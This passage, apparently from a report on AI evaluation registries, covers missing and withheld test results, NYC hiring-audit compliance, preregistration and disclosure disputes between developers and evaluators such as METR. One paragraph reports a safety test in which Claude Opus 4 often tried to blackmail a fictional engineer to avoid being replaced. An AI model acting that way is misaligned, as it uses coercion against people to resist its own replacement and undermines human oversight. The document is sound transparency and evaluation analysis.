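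Developers were the only source for 15.1% of the combinations that involved agent benchmarks, compared with 0.8% for safety benchmarks. The safety figure is probably too low, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta publish many safety results in their system cards but were not among the organisations that supplied Every Eval Ever, the site's source of scores.

Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that the collection contains too many English-language benchmarks and too many of the largest models. It has only 101,955 results, so it can't include all 162,616 runs that Every Eval Ever took from alphaXiv. The percentages describe this collection and may not hold for AI evaluations in general. The audit measured only the blanks inside entries. To find out how many entries are missing altogether, an operator needs a second list to compare with the first.

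### Estimating what two lists both missed

Biologists have long estimated the number of fish in a lake by marking some, putting them back, and later making a second catch. If half of the marked fish turn up in the second catch, that catch probably contains about half of all the fish in the lake. This method, called the *Lincoln–Petersen estimate*, also works for two lists of evaluations, where entries on the first list are treated as the marked fish.

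Here is an invented example. A group of hospitals has a list of 120 safety evaluations, and a university's crawler has found 200. Sixty are on both lists. The crawler found half of the hospitals' 120, so if it is equally good at finding the rest, its 200 entries are half of everything:

total = (120 × 200) / 60 = 400

The two lists together contain 120 + 200 − 60 = 260 different evaluations, so about 140 of the estimated 400 are on neither. Chance affects the size of the overlap, and the usual formula for the margin of error gives a total between about 340 and 460.

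The estimate can be wrong by far more than that, because some evaluations are easier to find than others. Everybody who compiles a list will include tests of ChatGPT, and few will notice a test of a small Portuguese medical model. Suppose the same 120 and 200 entries divide like this:

| | Hospitals' list | Crawler's list | On both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular models | 80 | 100 | 50 | 160 |
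| Obscure models | 40 | 100 | 10 | 400 |
| Both groups added up | 120 | 200 | 60 | 560 |

The total is now 560, and 300 evaluations are missing instead of 140. The single calculation was too low because popular models supplied most of the overlap, which made both lists look more complete than they were. Grouping the entries first corrects part of the error, but evaluations also differ within each group, so even 560 is probably too low.

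Copying between lists has the same effect. If the hospitals copied 20 of their entries from the crawler's list, they found only 100 themselves, 40 of which the crawler also found, and the estimate rises from 400 to 500. Lists of AI evaluations often take entries from one another, as Evaluation Cards does from Every Eval Ever, so an operator should check where each entry came from before comparing two lists.

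Two other problems make the estimate too high. If the software misses 15 of the 60 shared evaluations because the lists spell the names differently, the overlap falls to 45 and the estimate rises to 533. This is a serious risk, since Evaluation Cards matched only 77.4% of benchmark names correctly. The overlap is also too small when the lists have different specialities. A list of tests of downloadable models would share almost no entries with a list of tests of commercial services, so the formula would produce a total that is far too high.

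The method counts only evaluations that had some chance of appearing on both lists. Private tests had no such chance, so the estimate of 400 (or 560) includes only published evaluations. To learn about unpublished ones, researchers have to start with the organisations that should have run a test and look for results from each.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, gave researchers a chance to estimate missing entries. Employers may not use automated software to screen job applicants unless an independent auditor has tested it for racial and gender bias within the past year. Employers must post a summary of the audit on their own websites, and the city runs no central directory of these summaries.

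Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, randomly sampled 391 employers from a list made up mostly of firms that hire Cornell University graduates. In late 2023, 155 students searched the employers' websites for up to 30 minutes each, as a determined job applicant might. They often gave up after clicking through 17 or more pages. The study found audits from 18 employers, about 5%. The researchers also emailed the employers and received 26 replies, which included two audits the students had missed.

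The 5% is not a compliance rate. The law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides whether that describes its own. If the law applied to 20 of the 391 employers, 90% of them complied. If it applied to 200, only 9% did. Wright and colleagues call this situation *null compliance* and list seven possible reasons for a blank:

- The employer doesn't use such software.
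- It has not heard of the law.
- It has decided that the law doesn't cover its software.
- It is still looking for an auditor.
- It has an audit and has decided not to publish it.
- It informs applicants by email or post.
- It published the audit where nobody could find it.

Some employers probably held back audits. Several auditing firms told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The published numbers fit this account. Auditors report an *impact ratio*, the rate at which the software selects members of one group divided by the rate for the group with the highest rate. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. American regulators treat anything lower as a possible sign of discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios that the study collected were below 0.8, although auditors said in interviews that many tools on the market,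 perhaps most, fail that test.

The law gives employers a reason to withhold bad results. It sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply with a ratio of 0.5, but publishing that number could help somebody sue for discrimination. Withholding it costs at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single violation, and a federal lawsuit could cost far more.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found more audits in a longer search, which took hundreds of hours over more than a year. By November 2024, the researchers had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. About 2% of the 500 largest American companies had a report. Employers and auditors often overwrote an old audit by posting the new one at the same address, so the researchers saved permanent copies. They still had to drop one report that disappeared before they saved it. Columbia News Service's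 *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that two of the 25 companies on a public tracker had taken their audits down.

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the New York State Comptroller's December 2025 audit of how the city enforces the law. City officials had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. The city relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to its hotline never reached the right department.

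The choice of companies was a bigger flaw. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the 32 came from lists of employers that had already published an audit. The city could learn whether the published audits were adequate, but not how many were missing. Its officials told the Comptroller that they saw no evidence of widespread violations, but they had hardly looked among employers with no published audit, where the violations would be. They agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full, but declined to create a process for finding violators without waiting for a complaint.

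The city now has more staff to do so. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that in September the department announced a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. A change in the law would help more. Wright and colleagues recommend that the law cover any software that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer says it uses the scores, and that employers publish their audits in one shared place. The law could also require employers to file an entry when they conclude that it doesn't cover them, as the EU's AI Act does for providers that exempt their own systems.

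### Tests that only the developer sees

AI developers can also choose which results to publish, so a correct registry entry can mislead because related results are missing. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. Before releasing Llama 4, Meta tested 27 private variants there. A developer could see how all its variants scored and publish only the best.

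This can raise a score even if the variants are equally good. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each of the 27 deserves a rating of 1,400, and that the luck of the votes moves each rating up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of 27 random errors is on average about two standard deviations above zero:

expected best rating = 1,400 + 2 × 10 = 1,420

The published entry would show 1,420, with no sign that 20 of those points were luck. If the variants really differ in quality, part of the gain is real. New votes after the launch would also correct the rating over time, but only after the announcements had quoted it. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, a rival developer, and the site's operators disputed parts of the analysis. The arithmetic doesn't depend on who is right about Meta, and a reader still needs to know how many variants a developer tried.

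Developers can be similarly selective with benchmarks. Carro, Burnell and colleagues point out in *PREP-Eval* that recent system cards from the largest developers give very little information about why the developer reported particular benchmarks, or whether it ran others and left them out. A developer can also compare its model only with rivals that do worse, or pick the most flattering metric.

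Whole models can also go missing. Reuters reported on September 28, 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI deserves some credit for acting on a bad result. But the reporting duties in California's SB 53 start when a developer releases a model, so the law does not require OpenAI to publish a report of these tests.

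Omitting unreleased models distorts the overall record of safety testing. If a developer tests ten models and shelves the two that fail, a registry of released models will show eight passes and no failures. Readers could wrongly conclude that the tests are too easy or that the models are all safe.

### Preregistration

*Preregistration* means publicly recording the plan for an evaluation before running it. This leaves a record that a test was due even if nobody publishes the result, as registration does for overdue clinical trials.

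PREP-Eval is a protocol for doing this with AI. It has six phases, shown here with an invented example of a hospital that wants to test ChatGPT for Healthcare:

1. **Goals.** The hospital wants to know whether nurses can rely on the product's advice about chest pain, and decides that it will accept unsafe advice in at most 1% of emergencies.
2. **Design.** It chooses 300 past emergencies with known outcomes, and will count an answer as unsafe if it advises the patient to stay at home.
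3. **Project plan.** It sets a timetable and budget, then files everything so far in a repository that stamps it with the date.
4. **Data collection.** It tries out a few cases, fixes any problems, and runs the rest.
5. **Analysis.** It calculates the results as planned and looks for unexpected patterns.
6. **Conclusions.** It files a final report that explains every change from the plan.

The hospital may change its plan. Suppose nine of the 300 answers are unsafe, which is 3%, and the hospital then excludes 40 cases as ambiguous, including seven of the unsafe ones. Its new figure is two out of 260, or 0.8%, which meets the target. The exclusions may be justified, but anyone who compares the report with the plan will see that the hospital made them after it had the results.

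A dishonest tester could run the evaluation first and file the "plan" afterwards. Carro and colleagues suggest that outside reviewers ask for small changes to each plan, which a tester who has already finished could not easily make. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a neater solution, which is to file a plan for testing models that have not been released yet. P-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives the desired result. The researchers first tested 14 existing models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, with 11 configurations of each. On March 25, 2026, they filed their data, configurations, settings and rules for excluding answers, along with a rule for which future models would count. They then ran the plan on six models released after that date, which they could not have tested in advance.

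A registry could check this automatically by comparing the plan's date with the model's release date. The check would work only for outsiders, because developers can test their own models for months before release, which makes an early plan from a developer much weaker evidence.

Preregistration takes time because testers have to document their work throughout instead of writing it up at the end. Carro and colleagues accept that this can take more resources than other approaches, but they argue that careful planning partly makes up for it, since a team that discovers after an expensive test that it has too few cases has to start again.

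A stronger objection is that preregistration takes time, and outside testers often have little of it before a launch. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol is poorly suited to very short deadlines, purely exploratory work and well-established routine tests, which would exclude much of what developers do. However, routine tests are the easiest to plan in advance. A developer could file one standing plan listing the benchmarks and settings it will use for every new model, then add a line for each model. Exploratory testers can't list their prompts in advance, but they can record how many people will work for how long. Carro and colleagues also note that the UK's AISI uses preregistration to speed up its work.

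The other main objection is that a public plan could reveal test questions that developers might then train on, describe dangerous capabilities, or show competitors that a new model is coming. PREP-Eval therefore allows private plans, which testers can share with a review board or another trusted party.

A tester can keep a plan private and still prove its date by logging its hash, as an auditor could with a confidential report. The tester should first add a long random string to the plan so that a competitor can't confirm guesses about a short plan by checking them against the hash. Manifund's *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims*, a funding appeal from someone building a file format for this purpose, reports that the Evaluation Cards framework also mentions hashes of private plans.

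Even with hashes, a developer on Chatbot Arena could have filed 27 sealed plans, opened the one that went well and never mentioned the others. To expose this, the registry would need to show how many plans each organisation has sealed and opened, and the date by which it promised to open each one. A reader who saw "27 sealed, 1 opened, 26 overdue" would learn most of what the single score left out, without learning anything about the tests. Each organisation would also have to file under a verified name, or it could spread its plans over several accounts.

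Almost nobody files plans in advance for AI evaluations yet. In June 2026, the preregistration link field in Evaluation Cards was filled in for 0.0% of the 635 benchmarks, though, as with the site's other blank fields, some plans may exist that nobody linked. The funding appeal cites a draft from the US standards agency NIST and a paper by 48 authors as support for recording plans in advance, but PREP-Eval does not specify who would run the repository.

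## When a developer declines to register

Some entries are missing because a developer decided not to supply them. The developer may publish nothing, publish weeks after launch or only on its own site, withhold part of a result, or stop someone else's result from appearing. An index can work around some of these choices without the developer's help.

### Forms of refusal

In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. According to Fortune's *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, the company said GPT-4.1 did not need one because it was not a "frontier" model. OpenAI made that classification itself, and a registry that asked developers for cards only on frontier models would leave the same decision to each developer.

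Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but didn't publish the model card until weeks later, and an AI governance expert called the card "meager" and "worrisome". Google had promised the Biden White House that it would publish reports on all significant new models. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* notes that some people argue the promise set no deadline. Even so, for those weeks nobody outside the company could tell whether it had tested the model for dangerous abilities. Google left a similar gap in February 2026, when it relied on its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro for the updated Deep Think mode.

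The mildest form of declining to register is publishing only on one's own site. OpenAI and Anthropic write long system cards, but in May 2026 neither was supplying results to Every Eval Ever. A crawler can fill most of this gap.

A developer can also withhold evidence by leaving it out of a document, which is harder for readers to notice than a blacked-out paragraph. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found no specific redactions that Anthropic wanted it to comment on. But Anthropic's report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, including internal tests and a staff survey that Anthropic only summarised.

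Blocking other people's results is the hardest form of non-registration for an index to detect. On Hugging Face, a model's author can close an outsider's submission, which leaves some trace, but a contract can prevent publication altogether. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the AI company's consent. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as recently as October 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what outside evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

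### Listing blanks and letting others file

A registry's easiest response is to list the developer anyway and show what is missing. Evaluation Cards does this for every model, but so few of its scores are fully documented that a blank doesn't embarrass any particular developer. A list of the companies that refused a specific request would put more pressure on them.

Third parties can also file results. The EvalEval Coalition's guide for policymakers includes an example from the site in which third parties supplied 69% of a leading model's record and the developer supplied 31%. A developer that never files anything can still have a fairly full entry.

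However, outsiders can only file results from tests they can run themselves. They could run benchmarks on GPT-4.1 after its release, but they couldn't reconstruct the safety tests OpenAI ran beforehand or tell which tests it skipped.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored companies that would not cooperate. Their index uses 100 yes-or-no indicators of whether a company discloses particular facts. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators concern the data, computing power and other resources behind a model, 30 concern the model and its tests, and 36 concern its distribution and use.

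*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* asked 23 companies in April 2025 to submit reports on their flagship models. Seven agreed, down from 14 the year before. The team chose six of the others for their importance and wrote their reports from company websites, code repositories, model cards, papers and regulatory filings. It gave the remaining ten no score. The index names nine of them. Zhipu AI and Stability AI did not reply, while 01.AI, Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia declined.

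The 13 scored companies averaged 40.69 out of 100 and fell into three groups.

| Group and average score | Filed their own report | Scored from public information |
|---|---|---|
| Top, 78 | AI21 Labs, IBM, Writer | None |
| Middle, 36 | Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek |
| Bottom, 15 | None | Midjourney, Mistral, xAI |

The companies that filed scored higher, but filing is only part of the reason, since open companies are also more willing to file. Anthropic didn't file and OpenAI did, yet Anthropic disclosed enough to earn every point that OpenAI earned except two, which covered rewards for finding flaws and rules on keeping user data. Declining to file is therefore weak evidence of secrecy.

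The other reason is that searches miss things. For the six companies that didn't file, the team ran an AI agent alongside its own researchers. On average, the agent found more than the researchers on 13 of the 100 indicators and less on eight. The researchers had spent weeks searching, so an index that relied on one careful reading would probably leave many indicators blank even though the companies had disclosed the information. The agent also returned irrelevant material that looked relevant, and experts had to check what it found.

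Two members of the team scored each indicator separately. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the other 138 by discussion. Every company, whether or not it had filed a report, then received its draft scores and had a week to send a first response. Many also discussed the scores with the team by email or in meetings. By the end, companies had clarified, corrected or updated an average of 18.9 indicators, and the average score had risen by 9.71 points. The rise came partly from the team correcting its mistakes and partly from new disclosure, and the published averages don't separate the two.

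The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, but the fall is hard to interpret because the team wrote 55 new indicators, left only nine unchanged and made several others stricter. Mistral and Anthropic both filed in 2024 but not in 2025. Mistral's score fell by 37 points and Anthropic's by five. Meta filed in both years and still lost 29 points. Some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

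The best evidence that the method works comes from the 2024 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, when companies' reports disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Every company that had also been in the 2023 edition disclosed something new. But half as many companies filed reports in 2025, and some of those that stopped faced no penalty. Microsoft filed in 2024 but declined in 2025 and received no score, while Mistral stopped filing and scored near the bottom. Companies would have less reason to refuse if the team scored everyone it invited, but the 2025 edition already took a year to produce. That edition is the latest on the project's official page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

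Of the companies that declined, one did not see itself as an AI developer, another was too busy, and a third argued that this kind of transparency is not appropriate for companies that sell to businesses. That argument is hard to accept, because IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs all sell mainly to businesses and had the three highest scores.

### Leaving the reaction to others

A registry can also record the refusal and let buyers, platforms, journalists or regulators decide how to respond. In May 2025, the month after the criticism over GPT-4.1, OpenAI opened a Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page on how it tests its models for dangerous abilities and other problems. The timing suggests that the criticism helped prompt it, but OpenAI may have planned the page earlier. OpenAI published the hub on its own site, so it still decided what to include.

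When a company ignores its critics, regulators have more power to make it publish. California's SB 53 now requires covered developers to publish a report when they release a new model. A registry could help the state by listing each model's release date beside the date of its report, which would have made Google's delay in 2025 obvious. Buyers could also check these dates and wait for the report before purchasing.

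### How to read a blank

EvalEval's guide for developers calls an undisclosed detail "a claim deliberately not made", and its guide for policymakers uses "intentionally" instead of "deliberately". The EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* is more cautious. It calls an absent field "a claim not made" and adds that silence about a safety benchmark "is itself information".

The rule stops the site from guessing a missing score, avoids treating a gap as an error or a failure, and gives developers a reason to fill it. But the word "deliberately" describes the developer's intent, which the site has no evidence about.

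A two-person company that adapts a free model to summarise medical notes might leave its entry blank because it has no money for safety tests. That is a choice in a loose sense, but the company isn't hiding anything. A second company might never have heard of Evaluation Cards and made no decision about its entry, because somebody else's script added its model. This must be common, because only 30 organisations supplied the site's results for thousands of models. A third developer, perhaps a student, might have no results to withhold because they never tested the model.

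In all three cases, "a claim not made" is correct and "deliberately" is wrong or misleading. The stronger wording would mostly harm small developers. It suits a large company with a safety team and a publishing department better, since such a company probably knows what it left out.

Some blanks also belong to tests that don't apply to the model. *AGENT-O* (2026) handles this well in its review of 279 papers by marking each topic as present, partial, missing or not applicable. It found that 32 papers gave no information on how the systems ran, and that the topic did not apply to another 19. Counting all 51 as missing would have increased the number of omissions by more than half.

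A registry could replace the single blank with a short list of statuses:

| Status | Who sets it | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Not asked | Registry | Nothing about the developer |
| Asked on a given date, no reply | Registry | The developer may be unwilling, too small to answer, or gone |
| Declined | Registry, with the developer's reason | The developer made a choice |
| Not tested | Developer | The developer has no result to share |
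| Tested, result withheld | Developer or evaluator | A result exists, and a buyer can ask for it |
| Not applicable | Either, with a reason | The test doesn't suit this model |

The word "deliberately" would then be accurate for entries marked as declined or withheld. A developer with a bad result could still choose "not tested", but unlike staying silent, that would put a false statement on the public record, which a former employee or a lawsuit could expose.

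Sending the requests takes little work, since an index already has a list of models and can usually find an address for the developer. The Foundation Model Transparency Index's more lenient treatment of explained gaps is also worth copying. It generally gives a company the point if a contract prevents disclosure and the company explains this clearly, or if the company lacks the information and names the supplier that has it.

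### Reasons to withhold, and ways to publish less

Developers have several reasons for withholding results, and each calls for a different kind of entry.

The strongest reasons for declining to register are safety and security. A report on how a model helped a tester plan a biological attack could teach readers to do the same, and a description of a weakness in a company's defences could help a thief. The entry can leave out the method, with the omission marked, and still give the date, the tester, the kind of risk and the overall finding.

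Trade secrets are harder, because outsiders can't judge whether a detail is valuable to rivals. One person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what AI companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a risk. A registry section that only regulators can read would help, and the EU already plans one for police and border-control systems. A regulator could check whether the secret parts support the public summary, although a buyer would learn only that an official had access to them. The agency would also need enough skilled staff to read the files.

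The work of registering is a problem mostly for small companies, and the obvious answer is to accept partial entries. Reuel and colleagues designed Evaluation Cards so that a record with only some fields filled in can still be compared with others. A registry can reduce the work further by drafting the entry and asking the developer only to correct it.

Legal exposure is the most awkward reason. The Foundation Model Transparency Index attributes some of the secrecy about training data to copyright lawsuits. This secrecy also makes test results harder to trust, because outsiders need to know what a model trained on to check whether it saw a benchmark's questions. None of the 13 companies in the index adequately disclosed this overlap. Registering only the fact that a test took place would not reassure a company's lawyers, because an opponent in court would then know which document to demand.

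Companies seldom give fear of bad publicity as a reason for declining to register. In May 2025 Anthropic published a 120-page system card for Claude Opus 4 that described a test in which the model often tried to blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid being replaced. The test made headlines, and Fortune suggested that the reaction might make other companies less open. A registry could reduce this effect a little by showing which other developers have run a comparable test, so that a company reporting a bad result would appear next to competitors that report nothing.

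A registry entry is useful even if it records only that a test took place. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and wrote a private report for each company. The companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public version, according to *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* from Backlist. A registry could list the four private reports by company and date. The hospital buyer from earlier could not read them but would know to ask OpenAI for a summary.

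### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

On November 5, 2026, METR published its findings on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR staff had worked with the company from August 12 to October 29, interviewing employees and seeing data on training, computing power and unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but stressed that this number was very uncertain.

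METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the top that Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In return, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

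Here is how a registry might record the assessment:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Evaluator | METR, at Anthropic's invitation |
| Payment | None, though AI companies give METR free use of their models |
| Subject | How fast Anthropic's models are improving, and how much AI contributes |
| Access | Internal data, unreleased models' results, staff interviews |
| Finding | About 2 times as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 |
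| Withheld | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |
| Who withheld it, and why | Anthropic, to avoid helping other developers |
| Can readers check the finding? | Only in part |

Existing formats lack the last three rows. Without them, the entry would look as reliable as a test that anyone could repeat. The assessment also concerns a company rather than a particular model, so it would have no natural place in a directory like Every Eval Ever.

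Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" to go faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about.

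The safety argument is reasonable, since a description of how to speed up AI research could speed it up elsewhere. It also conveniently serves Anthropic's commercial interest, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. No outsider can tell how much each motive contributed. An evaluator that has seen the redacted material can help by saying whether it thinks the redactions were justified. METR (2025) did this in October 2025 for an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, and found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked. METR's November 2026 table helps to some extent by showing readers where the gaps are.

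The amount of text removed from a report is a poor guide to how much the redaction matters. METR also removed material from its report on OpenAI's GPT-5, including longer extracts of the model's reasoning and details of a checklist, but Lucas Sato of METR said none of this had affected its conclusions. For the Anthropic assessment, METR acknowledged that readers have to trust its judgement more than would be ideal. A single yes-or-no field would mark both reports as "redacted", so the registry needs to record whether the conclusions depend on the missing parts.

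METR could also compare what Anthropic published with what it withheld. Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI that had not yet reached a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the confidential version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was probably true, but readers could not have known whether it meant 1.2 or 1.97. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

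This is the best argument for recording confidential evidence in a registry even when nobody else can read it. If an entry shows that a reviewer has read both versions, readers have some protection against a misleading summary. An entry for the August report alone would have given readers the weaker claim.

Despite its redactions, the assessment moved many readers towards expecting faster progress, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, although he had already expected the result. Those readers were relying on METR's reputation, which is reasonable with a careful evaluator but would be unwise with an unknown one.

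### Disputes between developers and evaluators

A developer that disagrees with a published result needs a way to answer it. Replies were useful to the Foundation Model Transparency Index, where the average company clarified or corrected its disclosures on almost a fifth of the indicators after seeing its draft scores. The team considered these replies but made the final decision on every score. This worked because the indicators measure whether a company has disclosed something, which a link to the right document usually settles.

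Disagreements over judgement are harder to settle. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. One objection was that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its size, framing and question wording. METR later published an updated review. A registry should hold Anthropic's report and both reviews and link them to one another. It should not decide who is right, and it would need a panel of experts to do so credibly.

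It can decide factual questions, such as whether the evaluator tested the right version of the model or copied a number correctly. The developer should get a fixed period to reply, perhaps the week that the index allowed for a first response. The entry should then appear with or without the reply, because otherwise a developer could delay a bad result by not answering.

An evaluator working inside a company may have to settle the dispute before it can publish. In October 2026 Anthropic described three tiers of access for such evaluators, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Evaluators in the first tier examine a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio was in this tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Evaluators in the second tier get more information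 and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require redactions, but the evaluators may challenge them publicly. METR is in the third tier, with similar publishing rights and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk staff.

OpenAI made agreements with four evaluators on November 16. Apollo Research's terms are the best documented, and Mowshowitz quotes them at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. If Apollo learns something from an employee and cannot establish it independently, it may publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may tell readers so.

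This last term handles disputes cleverly, since readers learn that OpenAI would not vouch for something even if they never learn what. Much still depends on OpenAI's good faith, because an employee may hold back if the company will later have to confirm the remark. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

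A favourable review is weaker evidence if the evaluator needed the company's approval to publish, because the company could have blocked an unfavourable one. An audit entry should therefore state who had the final say over publication.

Like the clearinghouse list suggested earlier, a registry could also open an entry when the two sides sign an agreement, before there is anything to dispute. Apollo plans to place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, one on what the model's training rewarded and another on testing, internal use and whether monitoring would detect misbehaviour. The registry could list both reports now as pending. If neither had appeared by the summer of 2027, readers would know to ask Apollo and OpenAI why.
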